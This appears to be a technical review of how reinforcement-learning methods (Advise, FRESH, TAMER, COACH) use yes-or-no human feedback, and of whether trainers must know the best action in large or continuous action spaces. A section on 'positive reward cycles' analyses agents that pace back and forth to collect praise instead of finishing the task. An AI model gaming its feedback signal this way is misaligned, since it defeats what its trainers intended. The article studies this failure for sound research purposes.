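# Asking People Whether an Agent Chose the Best Action: Binary Feedback in Reinforcement Learning and Its Limits in Large and Continuous Action Spaces

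## The question put to the person, and the claim about its limits

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The reward usually comes from a formula that a programmer wrote in advance. Good formulas are hard to write, and learning from them alone can take millions of attempts, so researchers have looked for ways to have a person watch the agent during training and tell it how it is doing. In one simple version, the person answers yes or no when asked whether a single action was right.

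In 2023, a group from IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin objected that people must know the best action in each state to say whether an agent chose it. The group added that people can find it hard to judge behaviour in such detail in complex or continuous settings. Whether the objection holds depends on exactly what the person is asked and what kind of actions the agent can take.

### A car on a motorway

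Take a program that drives a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. At each step it receives a state, a description of the situation: where the car is, how fast it is going, and the same for the nearest few cars. It then picks an action, such as slowing down or moving one lane to the left. The rule by which it picks is its policy, written $\pi$. A policy may involve chance, in which case $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. After each action the program receives a reward, which is just a number: perhaps a small plus for every second at a safe speed and a large minus for a crash. (Researchers call the whole package of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that link one state to the next a Markov decision process.)

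The next reward alone is a poor guide, because a burst of speed that pays now may end in a crash three seconds later. The program therefore tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the sum the car can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is the difference between them:

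$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

It measures how much better an action is than what the car would do on average in that state. Suppose the car is closing on a slow lorry, and its current policy holds speed four times out of five and brakes gently otherwise (these numbers are invented).

| Action | Probability under the current policy | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.8 | 10 | −0.4 |
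| Brake gently | 0.2 | 12 | +1.6 |
| Move to the left lane | 0 | 13 | +2.6 |
| Speed up | 0 | 4 | −6.4 |

The state value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4. Braking is worth 12, which is 1.6 more than the car's usual behavior, although the lane change would have been better still. An action can therefore be better than usual without being the best, so anyone who asks a person for a yes or no has to decide which of the two to ask about.

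### What a yes means, and what else one could ask

A binary action label is a teacher's yes-or-no judgment (good or bad, right or wrong, +1 or −1) of one action taken in one state. The teacher may be a person or a program standing in for one. In *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, the agent may receive "right" or "wrong" after it acts. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) instead show the person recorded games, slowed down if necessary, and let her mark an action as good, bad or not sure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) codes the answer as −1, 0 or +1.

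On the strictest reading, a yes means that the action was the best one available. This reading relies on the best-action assumption, which is that each state has a best action and the person giving labels knows it. Griffith and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They suppose that the person knows the right answer and that errors arise only between what she means and what the agent receives. They acknowledge that a state may have several equally good actions, but assume that the person knows and intends only one. Where their test games offered more than one, they added a small penalty to the others so that a single best action remained. Xiao and colleagues also assume exactly one best action per state, but they do not require an expert, and their "not sure" button allows for times when the person does not know. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi,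 2021) sets a slightly weaker requirement for methods that shape the policy directly, saying that the user should know a near-optimal policy.

A yes can also mean that the action was better than what the agent usually does, which makes the label a rough report of the action's advantage. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) defend this reading in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, and they found that people's feedback on the same action changes with how the learner behaved before. In the motorway example, gentle braking gets a no on the best-action reading and a yes on the advantage reading. Once the car has learned to change lanes every time, the state value rises to 13, the advantage of braking falls to −1, and the yes becomes a no. A teacher who answers this way has to recognise an improvement but doesn't need to know which action is best. *Recent Advances in Leveraging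 Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls such feedback policy-dependent, and contrasts it with feedback that depends only on the quality of the chosen action.

The person can give other kinds of feedback. She can score the action on a numerical scale, as in *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), or give a direction for changing it, such as "brake harder", as in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019). If she can drive, she can give a demonstration for the program to imitate. She can also give a preference by choosing which of two clips shows the better driving. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that preferences are so common in training language models that many people now use "human feedback" to mean only this. Finally, she can give a single verdict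 on a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions that makes up a drive, or on a segment of one.

### Big pictures and fine movements

The full titles of *FRESH* and *Deep TAMER* both contain the phrase "high-dimensional state spaces", which is accurate but easy to misread as describing the actions too. Warnell and colleagues used 15 minutes of human feedback to train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images with tens of thousands of dimensions. But Bowling has only four actions: do nothing, up, down and fire. Skiing, the other game that Xiao and colleagues used, has three, so a person watching either game has only a few alternatives to weigh.

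A large state is mostly a problem for the learner. The person just sees a bowling lane, even if the image consists of tens of thousands of numbers. The learner has to generalise from a few labelled images to unlabelled ones, which deep neural networks do well. A fine-grained set of actions is hard for the person too, because each yes or no has to distinguish one action from many similar ones.

Farama's *Actions* documents both discrete and continuous control of the same car in the driving simulator highway-env. In the discrete setting, the program chooses among five commands: lane left, lane right, faster, slower and idle. Each command sets a target lane or speed, which a built-in controller then tries to reach. In the continuous setting, the program sends two real numbers at each step, an acceleration between −5 and +5 metres per second squared and a steering angle of up to 45 degrees either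 way. Most drivers could say whether it was right to move left. Whether it was right to accelerate at 1.3 rather than 1.8 seems harder to judge, since over one second the difference changes the car's speed by only 1.8 kilometres per hour.

One can divide a continuous range into steps, but the number of actions grows fast as controls are added. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, give the example of an arm with seven joints. Three settings per joint give 3⁷ = 2,187 actions, and 21 settings give about 1.8 billion. The car's two controls, at 21 settings each (half a metre per second squared per step for the acceleration), give 441. Lillicrap and colleagues thought the method then dominant for Atari games, which must find the highest-valued action at every step, was probably hopeless with so many actions.

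Large action spaces are less of an obstacle for the learner than they were in 2015. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) limits each control to very few settings and splits the value of the whole action into separate parts, so the program never has to list every combination. *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses discrete choices, going from coarse to fine, and compares its method with continuous ones on simulated locomotion tasks, using either joint readings or pixels as input. However, these programs learn from a reward formula, which can score an acceleration of 1.3 as easily as one of 1.8, so their success doesn't show whether a person could do the same.

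Designers also have some control over how finely an agent's behaviour is divided into actions. Metz and colleagues point out that a household robot's actions might be motor commands to single joints or whole operations such as picking up an object. The yes-or-no question can therefore be hard or easy to answer for the same robot, depending on which level its designers choose.

### The claim of 2023

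In the introduction to *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) write that earlier work assumes a user who knows "a correct action in each state". They object that in a continuous action space "there might not be a large difference between performing two similar actions", and behaviour "can only be evaluated on a more global level". Their example is an autonomous vehicle. A small change in its speed is difficult to evaluate, but a person can more easily recognise that speeding up over many steps, until the driving becomes dangerous, is undesirable.

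When they review related work, they change the correct action to "the best action" and soften the conclusion, saying that it can be difficult for users to judge at such a low level in complex, high-dimensional or continuous environments. The change in wording matters because several accelerations may be correct where only one is best. The phrase about environments also groups large images with fine movements.

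Gajcin and colleagues' description of the earlier systems is only partly fair. Of the four systems they cite, the one by Xiao and colleagues fits. The system by Warnell and colleagues and the older TAMER system it builds on both collected scores. MacGlashan and colleagues designed theirs around feedback relative to the learner's current behaviour, so a yes need not mean "best". The system that fits most closely, by Griffith and colleagues, is missing from Gajcin and colleagues' reference list.

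The claim about people is more interesting than the claim about the literature, and it contains three statements that one can test separately:

1. A person who gives yes-or-no labels has to know the best action in each state, and in complex environments people often do not.
2. Similar actions in a continuous space differ too little for a person to judge.
3. Longer stretches of behaviour are easier to judge than single actions.

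When people don't know the best action, this harms only a method that treats a yes as meaning "best". It might not affect a method that treats a yes as meaning "better than before", so evidence about what people know has to be combined with evidence about how the algorithm uses their answers.

The phrase "differ too little" is ambiguous, because two accelerations can differ in how they look and in how they turn out. A person's inability to tell them apart is a serious defect if one of them ends in a collision, but a wrong label does almost no harm if both lead to nearly the same drive. The tolerance, meaning how far an action may lie from the best one and still count as right, also matters. A teacher who accepts any acceleration within half a metre per second squared of the ideal has a far easier job than one who must find the ideal itself, but the car she trains may be no more precise than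 that tolerance.

Feedback on a longer stretch of behavior can be easy for a person to give but teach the learner little. If a person marks five seconds of driving as dangerous, the learner still has to work out which actions in those five seconds made it dangerous, a problem called credit assignment.

Gajcin and colleagues argue for these statements but do not test them. Their agents all chose from discrete actions. The agent in the driving task had only five commands, so the small change of speed in their example could never come up for judgement. The feedback came from programs applying fixed rules. In the driving task, for example, the program marked every five-step stretch with more than two lane changes. No person judged any action or trajectory, and the paper leaves a user study to future work. The experiments also did not compare judgements of trajectories with labels on actions.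 They were designed to test whether feedback can repair a faulty reward formula, and the set-up is reasonable for that purpose, but it cannot show what people find hard.

### What could settle it

We can prove mathematically how many labels a learner needs from an idealised teacher as the set of actions grows, and how many wrong labels it can tolerate. Such proofs do not establish that any real person resembles that teacher.

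Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher so that they could control the quality of its answers. They marked the optimal actions by hand in advance, then made the program withhold feedback or give wrong feedback at chosen rates. Because this teacher is given the best actions, experiments with it can show what happens if the best-action assumption holds, or fails in a prescribed way, but they aren't evidence that it holds for people. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) adds that tests with simulated feedback mainly measure how quickly the agent learns and miss things like the trainer's frustration.

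The most relevant evidence comes from experiments with human trainers, but their results depend on both what people know and how fast they can press a button. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and they put the usual delay of human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, long enough for 6 to 24 decisions. A wrong label may therefore result from this delay rather than from the trainer's misjudging the action.

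Studies of perception can measure the smallest change in speed that people notice. People cannot judge changes they do not notice, but a passenger may also feel the car speed up and have no idea whether it should have. Finding out whether the yes-or-no question itself is at fault requires comparing it with other questions. An experiment could give everyone the same task and the same amount of time, ask some people the yes-or-no question and others for which way to correct the action, a score, or a judgment of a longer stretch of driving, and then compare how well the resulting agents drive.

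## How algorithms turn a yes or no into a policy

The learning program receives a yes as a +1 attached to a state and action. How it uses that +1 depends on what its designers took the yes to mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sorts methods by whether the label changes the reward, the estimated value of an action, the policy itself, or only the choice made at the moment of acting. Advise, FRESH, TAMER and advantage-based COACH cover most of that range. All four can run on the same yes-or-no answers, but the person answering needs different knowledge for each.

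### Advise: labels as evidence

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, keeps a tally $D$ for each state-action pair, equal to the number of yes labels minus the number of no labels. It also uses a constant $C$, the teacher's consistency, which is the assumed probability that a label is correct. Setting $C = 0.8$ means assuming that one label in five is wrong.

Suppose that an action is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone labels it. A right action draws a yes with probability $C$ and a no with probability $1-C$, and a wrong action does the reverse. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

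$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{D}}{C^{D} + (1-C)^{D}}$$

Each no label cancels one yes label, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Five yes labels and three no labels have the same effect as two yes labels.

The agent also learns from the ordinary reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning for this, a method that holds a whole probability distribution for the value of each action instead of a single estimate. The program draws many samples from these distributions and counts how often each action comes out on top, which yields its own probability that the action is best. Advise multiplies this by the probability from the labels and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Here is the calculation for the car behind the lorry, with $C = 0.8$ and invented tallies:

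| Action | $D$ | Probability from labels | Agent's own probability | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 2 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 0.188 | 0.38 |
| Hold speed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Speed up | −1 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.12 |

The labels nearly double the probability of braking, but the car still holds its speed more often because its own experience favours that.

This formula judges each action by its own labels alone, so it leaves room for several right actions in one state. Griffith and colleagues derive it and then adopt a stricter one, for a person who has exactly one right action in mind. A yes to braking now also counts as evidence against everything else, and the weight of action $a$ becomes

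$$C^{D_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{b \neq a} D_b}$$

Each net yes multiplies an action's weight relative to the others by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 here, so the three actions get weights in the ratio 16 to 1 to ¼. Once the agent multiplies these weights by its own probabilities, braking ends up at 0.85, holding speed at 0.13 and speeding up at 0.02. The labels are the same as before, so the stronger effect comes entirely from the best-action assumption.

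Griffith and colleagues note that enough labels should lead the agent to the optimal policy for any $C$ other than 0.5. This is true if the teacher's mistakes are independent, so Advise copes much better with random slips than with a mistaken belief. A person who sincerely believes that braking is best, when changing lanes would be better, makes the same mistake every time. Setting $C$ at 0.8 offers little protection because the formula treats each repeated label as further confirmation, and ten net yes labels multiply the weight of braking by $4^{10}$, about a million.

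Each tally also needs enough answers to be useful. Griffith and colleagues' test games were small grids with four or five actions, where the same action often recurs in the same state. In a continuous action space, the car may never repeat an acceleration exactly, and a yes to 1.3 metres per second squared supports 1.31 no more than it supports an emergency stop.

Surveys classify Advise differently. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, list it as policy shaping. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a longer survey by some of the same people, lists it among methods that treat feedback as reward. The earlier classification is better because Griffith and colleagues explicitly reject treating feedback as reward, and their formulas never add a label to a reward.

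### FRESH: a classifier for the single best action

Xiao and colleagues train a neural network on the labels. Given a game screen $s$, the network outputs one number $f^{a}(s)$ for each action $a$, an estimate of the probability that $a$ is the best action there. The numbers sum to 1, which builds the best-action assumption into the network. Training reduces a loss, a measure of how badly the outputs fit the labels. For a labelled action $a_i$, with $h = 1$ for a yes and $h = 0$ for a no, the loss is

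$$-h \log f^{a_i}(s) \;-\; (1-h) \log \sum_{a \neq a_i} f^{a}(s)$$

A yes leaves only the left-hand term of the loss, which shrinks as the probability of the labelled action approaches 1. A no leaves only the right-hand term, which shrinks as the total probability of the other actions grows, but the label doesn't indicate which of them should become more likely. Suppose the network initially assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four actions in Bowling. A yes to "fire" produces a loss of 1.39 and a no produces 0.29, so a yes causes a much larger correction. Yet Xiao and colleagues collected only about one "good" label for every five "bad" ones.

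If a tolerant person approves "up" and "down" equally often on the same screen, the loss is lowest when each has a probability of 0.5. The output then looks exactly like doubt about which action is best, even though the person was sure that both were fine.

Xiao and colleagues guard against unreliable outputs with an ensemble of ten sets of output layers on top of shared image-processing layers. Each set starts from random values and trains on a different random sample of the labels. The average of the ten determines the predicted best action. The confidence is 1 minus the standard deviation of the ten votes, and the program ignores predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold.

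The formula takes the standard deviation of the actions' positions in the list, which has a strange consequence. Number the Bowling actions 1 for nothing, 2 for up, 3 for down and 4 for fire. If five votes go to action 1 and five to action 2, the confidence is 0.47. If the same even split falls on actions 1 and 4, it is −0.58. With the threshold that Xiao and colleagues chose for actions, anything above zero passes, so the numbering alone decides whether the prediction survives. The harm was probably small, since about 97 percent of the predictions passed anyway. (The formula would make better sense for a list of accelerations in ascending order, where neighbours really are alike.)

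A prediction that passes turns into a reward:

$$r = r_e + 0.2\, r_a + 0.1\, r_s$$

Here $r_e$ is the game's own reward, and $r_a$ is 1 if the agent took the predicted best action and 0 otherwise. The person may also label screens as good or bad, regardless of the action, and $r_s$ is the bonus for reaching a good one. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, then learns from the total. This is reward shaping, which adds the person's feedback to the game's reward, so the two can conflict.

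FRESH, the method of Xiao and colleagues, needs a list of actions because its loss adds up the probabilities of all the other actions, its prediction picks the largest entry, and its bonus depends on an exact match. With a continuous range of actions, such as accelerations, the network would have to output a probability density, under which any single acceleration has a probability of zero. The probability of all the other accelerations would still be 1, and since $-\log 1 = 0$, the network would learn nothing from a no. The agent would also practically never match the predicted best action exactly and receive the bonus. A designer could divide the range into steps or accept near misses, but FRESH gives no rule for deciding how near is near enough.

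### TAMER and Deep TAMER: predicting the verdict

Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) tries to predict what the person would answer. It fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ to the person's signals $f$ by regression, making the sum of squared errors as small as possible, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$\hat H = \arg\min_{H} \sum \big(H(s,a) - f\big)^2, \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

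With labels of +1 for yes and −1 for no, the best fit for an action is its average label. Three yes labels and one no give 0.5, and two of each give 0. The agent picks the action with the highest average, which is also the one with the highest rate of approval. This choice is greedy because the agent considers only the next label. The person therefore has to think ahead and withhold a yes from, for example, a burst of speed that seems fine now but ends in a crash.

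In TAMER, any number of actions can tie for the best score of +1, because the predictions need not sum to a fixed total. If a teacher accepts every acceleration within half a metre per second squared of the ideal, all of them score equally, and the car may settle on any of them. If her answers are less consistent near the edges of that range, the average score will peak near the middle, and the car could become more precise than any one of her answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a teacher must judge behaviour accurately but need not be able to perform the task.

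The regression works without a list of actions. The acceleration can be one of its inputs, so a label on 1.3 also shifts the prediction for 1.31. Choosing the greedy action is harder because it requires searching a continuous range at every step.

Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER first trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them, so that the program doesn't have to learn to interpret images from the few human labels. It also stores the labels in a buffer and trains on each one many times, whereas the original TAMER learned from each label once.

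Both versions rely on the person's standard staying fairly steady. If she praises gentle braking less or starts answering no as the car improves, regression averages her old and new answers. MacGlashan and colleagues report that in one case from their robot trials, this made a TAMER agent unlearn what it had learned.

### Labels that arrive late

TAMER accounts for the trainer's reaction time by using a probability density for the delay, as *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes. The program uses this density to calculate how likely it is that the person was responding to each recent action.

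Suppose a person says yes, and the probability that they were judging the latest action is 0.3, the one before it 0.6, and the one before that 0.1. The original TAMER divides the label among the actions in proportion to these probabilities. Deep TAMER instead uses the full +1 as the target for each of the three actions and weights each action's error in the loss by its probability. Warnell and colleagues thought this better reflected the idea that a person judges individual actions.

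Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested what happens when a learner ignores delays in feedback. They used an eight-by-eight maze and a simulated teacher that answered yes when a move shortened the distance to the goal and no otherwise. The label came immediately 30 percent of the time, one step late 60 percent of the time and two steps late 10 percent of the time, so a learner that ignored the delay credited 70 percent of labels to the wrong move. A deep Q-network that added the labels to its reward beat one that learned from the reward alone when labels came promptly, but did no better when they came late.

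Arakawa and colleagues also write that ignoring delay can make human feedback harmful, but their maze results show only that the benefit disappeared. Their own method, DQN-TAMER, did better than the rest. It spread each label evenly over the last three moves, which did not match the true delays but was apparently close enough. This does not prove that the spreading made the difference, because DQN-TAMER also uses the labels in another way. It learns action values $\hat Q$ from the reward and predicted verdicts $\hat H$ from the labels, keeps them separate, and combines them only when it picks an action:

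$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \; \alpha_q \hat Q(s,a') + \alpha_h \hat H(s,a')$$

The weight $\alpha_h$ shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. The labels guide early exploration, and the reward determines the final policy. Comparing the simpler learner with and without delay therefore gives cleaner evidence about the effect of delay.

Griffith and colleagues left the problem for future work and treated each label as feedback on the action just performed. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because their trainers labeled recorded games and could work at their own pace.

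### Why summed labels can make an agent circle

The simplest way to use a label is to add it to the reward, or make it the only reward, and let a standard algorithm maximise the total over time. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which this often produced "positive reward cycles", loops that an agent repeats because each round earns more praise than blame.

A small calculation shows why. An agent stands in a corridor, five steps from the goal, and the episode ends when it arrives. The person gives +1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal earns

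$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4 \approx 4.9$$

Stepping forward and back for ever earns

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50$$

If the trainer rewards steps forward but doesn't punish steps back, the agent earns ten times as much reward by pacing back and forth as by finishing the task. If she gives −1 for every step back, pacing earns only about 0.5, and the agent does better to finish. So a trainer whose labels serve as rewards has to punish steps back as consistently as she rewards steps forward. Otherwise, she may train the agent to pace even if she knows the best action in every state.

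One way to prevent circling is to set the discount factor to zero, so that only the next label counts. In the corridor, a step forward then always has the higher value, 1 against 0. Najar and Chetouani report that Knox and Stone compared discount factors for human feedback and found zero better suited. TAMER's greedy choice of actions therefore also protects against circling. Some later versions look further ahead. The agent in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, for example, learns a long-run value from the predicted human reward and picks the actions that accumulate the most reward. MacGlashan and colleagues add that looking further ahead with TAMER requires a model of the environment and special handling of the end of an episode. In the corridor, the end matters because the agent stops receiving praise once it reaches the goal.

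Xiao and colleagues expected their FRESH agent to have the same trouble early in training, when it had few varied labels to learn from. They subtract a penalty whenever two successive screens are nearly identical, a sign that the agent is stuck. They also mention a more principled remedy called potential-based shaping, which assigns each state a score, rewards the agent when the score rises and penalizes it when the score falls. A loop that returns to its starting point then gives the agent no net reward.

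### Advantage-based COACH: the person as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues start from a family of algorithms called actor-critic. The actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The critic estimates state values from the rewards and comments on each step with the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. This number measures how much better or worse the step went than expected, and with accurate state values it equals the advantage on average. In advantage-based COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the person's label takes over this role. The human "replaces the critic", in the words of *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021). (A different method, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, has the same acronym.) In its basic form, the update after a label $f$ is

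$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)$ makes the action just taken more likely. A yes moves them in that direction, a no moves them the opposite way, and $\alpha$ scales the step. In the car example, the policy holds speed with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2. Suppose it stores one score per action, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A single yes to braking then raises the probability of braking from 0.20 to about 0.36, and a single no lowers it to about 0.10.

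MacGlashan and colleagues show that if every label equals the exact advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. They concede that a trainer would have to look inside the learner to give such labels. In practice, she estimates the learner's policy by watching it act.

A button press gives even less information than that estimate. Three-valued labels like those in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* set the direction of an update but don't show how good or bad the action was. In the lorry example, holding speed has an advantage of −0.4 and speeding up has one of −6.4, yet both get a no. When one network controls the car in thousands of situations, correcting a trivial fault in one can worsen a dangerous fault in another, and the labels don't show which fault matters more. MacGlashan and colleagues let trainers press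 the button several times and add up the presses, which gives some indication of magnitude but is more than a yes or no.

The update works without a list of actions. Suppose the car draws its acceleration from a bell curve centred on 1.3 metres per second squared and tries 1.8. A yes shifts the centre towards 1.8, and a no shifts it away, below 1.3. MacGlashan and colleagues claim that relative feedback has the advantage of giving the learner a direction to follow even when the space of policies is continuous. But the person has to notice that 1.8 was an improvement on 1.3. If she cannot tell them apart and says yes to everything, the shifts cancel out on average, and the car's acceleration drifts at random.

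COACH handles delayed feedback by assigning each label to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues set this delay to 6 steps on their robot, which fits only the fastest reactions, so the trainer may have been judging an action up to 18 steps before the one COACH credits. The deep version of COACH used a delay of 1 step, which lasted just over a second in its slower task. MacGlashan and colleagues reduce the effect of a wrong delay with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent gradients that lets one label adjust a run of earlier actions.

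### What the convergence proofs cover

A trainer may not answer as the algorithm's designers expect. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines whether COACH still works with three kinds of feedback. With policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches a fixed target policy and 0 if it does not. With reward feedback, she reports the action's immediate reward. With advantage feedback, she reports how the action compares with the learner's current behaviour.

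The original COACH algorithm can settle on a poor policy under policy and reward feedback because it ignores the discount factor and acts as if $\gamma$ were 1. In one example, an agent can go left for a small payoff now and a larger one later, about 14 in total, or go right for 10 at once. Going left is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but the original COACH would go left whatever the value of $\gamma$.

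Episodic COACH, a corrected version of COACH, multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ counts the steps since the episode began, and lets the eligibility trace accumulate without fading. Each action therefore gets credit for the discounted sum of the labels that follow it. Under reward feedback, that sum estimates the ordinary action value, and the expected update is the same as in REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. Episodic COACH therefore converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat place that is not a peak.

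Summing also works for advantages, even though they already take the future into account, because the average advantage under the agent's own policy is zero in every state. In the lorry example, the average is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0. The later labels therefore cancel on average, leaving only the label on the action itself. For the same reason, an agent can't on average gain anything by walking in circles if the person really reports advantages.

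The proof is weaker for policy feedback, the case closest to the best-action assumption. Shah and colleagues argue that an agent maximises the sum of the labels by following the target policy everywhere, since it then earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ and any deviation removes a term. They also show that if the learned policy is within a distance $\delta$ of one that is optimal for the labels, its value on the real task falls short of the best by at most $W\delta$, where $W$ is the largest absolute value that the best or worst policy achieves from the start. But they assume this closeness, and an algorithm that may stop at a local optimum or a saddle point does not guarantee it.

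The argument also sums over an infinite sequence of labels. The corridor trainer gave this kind of policy feedback, 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, and pacing still produced ten times as much reward as reaching the goal. In that case, the result holds only if the labels continue after the agent reaches the goal. The target can also be any fixed policy, so the theorem guarantees only that the agent follows the target, and the car drives well only if the person's target was good.

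Shah and colleagues supported the proofs with a simulation on a ten-by-ten grid, averaging ten runs of 150 episodes. Episodic COACH and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values, did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with policy feedback but failed with reward feedback, because it chose actions for their immediate reward. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback, though Shah and colleagues note that MacGlashan's group had seen it do better. A program supplied perfect labels throughout, so the simulation shows only how much performance depends on whether the algorithm uses labels the way the teacher means them.

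### A teacher who is wrong about the best action

| Method | Effect of a yes | What the person must know | Does it need a list of actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Adds to the evidence that this action is the right one | Which action is best | Yes |
| FRESH | Raises this action's share of a total of 1 | Which action is best | Yes |
| TAMER and Deep TAMER | Raises the predicted approval of this action | Whether the action deserves approval, given its consequences | Only to find the highest prediction |
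| Advantage-based COACH | Makes this action more likely than before | Whether the action improves on current behaviour | No |

Suppose a teacher believes that gentle braking, worth 12, is the best response to the lorry, and has never thought of changing lanes, worth 13. Under Advise, her repeated approval of braking soon outweighs almost anything the car learns from its own reward. Her mistake does less harm under FRESH, because braking earns a bonus of only 0.2 and the lane change is worth a point more. The car can still learn to change lanes unless bonuses in later states make up the difference.

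TAMER learns only from the trainer's feedback, so the result depends on her answer when the car happens to change lanes. If she says yes only to the action she thinks is best, the car will keep braking. If she approves of any sensible manoeuvre, both actions score +1 and the car may do either. COACH gives her a better chance to correct her mistake. Once the car brakes every time, a lane change has an advantage of +1, and she only needs to recognise it as an improvement when she sees it, even if she hadn't thought of it beforehand. If she sees the lane change and still prefers braking, COACH won't correct the mistake either.

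Gajcin and colleagues claim that the person giving feedback must know the best action. This is literally true of FRESH and of the strict formula in Advise, and roughly true of TAMER if "correct" means "worthy of approval". It is only loosely true of advantage-based COACH, where the other requirement in their objection, that the person can tell two similar actions apart, is harder to meet.

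## What mathematics says about yes-or-no labels when there are many actions

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin flip. When there are many actions to choose from, the answer usually carries far less, because it is nearly always no.

### Counting cells

Suppose the car may choose any acceleration from −3 to +3 metres per second squared. Divide this range into 30 cells of 0.2. Assume that exactly one cell is right, that all 30 are equally likely at first, and that the person never errs. Identifying the right cell takes $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits. If the car tries one cell and asks whether it was right, the answer is yes with probability 1/30, so it carries

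$$-\tfrac{1}{30}\log_2\tfrac{1}{30} \;-\; \tfrac{29}{30}\log_2\tfrac{29}{30} \;\approx\; 0.21 \text{ bits}$$

Each "no" rules out a cell, so later answers give more information, up to a full bit when two cells remain. The car needs about 15 questions on average if it tries one cell at a time.

If the person answers "more" or "less" instead, each answer halves the remaining range, and five questions are enough. The gap widens quickly when the agent has more controls, here with 30 settings each:

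| Controls | Cells | Average questions, one cell at a time | Questions answered "more" or "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Acceleration and steering | 900 | 450 | 10 |
| Seven joints of an arm | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 35 |

Answering one question per second, day and night, the person would need about 350 years to find the arm's right movement in a single state by checking one cell at a time.

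The small numbers in the last column apply only if a person can judge each control separately. A passenger can probably tell that a car should brake harder, however it steers. But when a robot arm misses a cup, several joints may be at fault, and the right angle for the elbow depends on what the shoulder does.

*PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) generalises this comparison. The learner sees one randomly drawn situation at a time and may ask one yes-or-no question about it from an allowed list. Each set of candidate answers has a difficulty score, which is the number of questions asked in a row divided by the fraction of the sorting that those questions accomplish. For the 30 cells, the score is 29 if the learner can ask only about single cells, and 5 if it can ask whether the right acceleration is higher than some value.

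The query dimension $D$ is the total number of questions needed across the situations that the learner must master separately. Ten unrelated traffic situations would have $D = 290$ with single-cell questions and $D = 50$ with higher-or-lower questions. If the learner may still be wrong in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations, it needs at least on the order of $D/\varepsilon$ examples. Hutton and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, about $D^2/\varepsilon$ examples are enough, or about $D/\varepsilon$ if some allowed question always splits the candidates into two groups of similar size, as higher-or-lower questions about a single control always can. The proofs assume one right answer per situation and a teacher who never errs, which is the strictest form of the best-action assumption.

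### When no action ever repeats

The cells were a simplification. If one exact acceleration is best and the person says yes only to that value, a no to 1.3 rules out 1.3 and leaves infinitely many other values.

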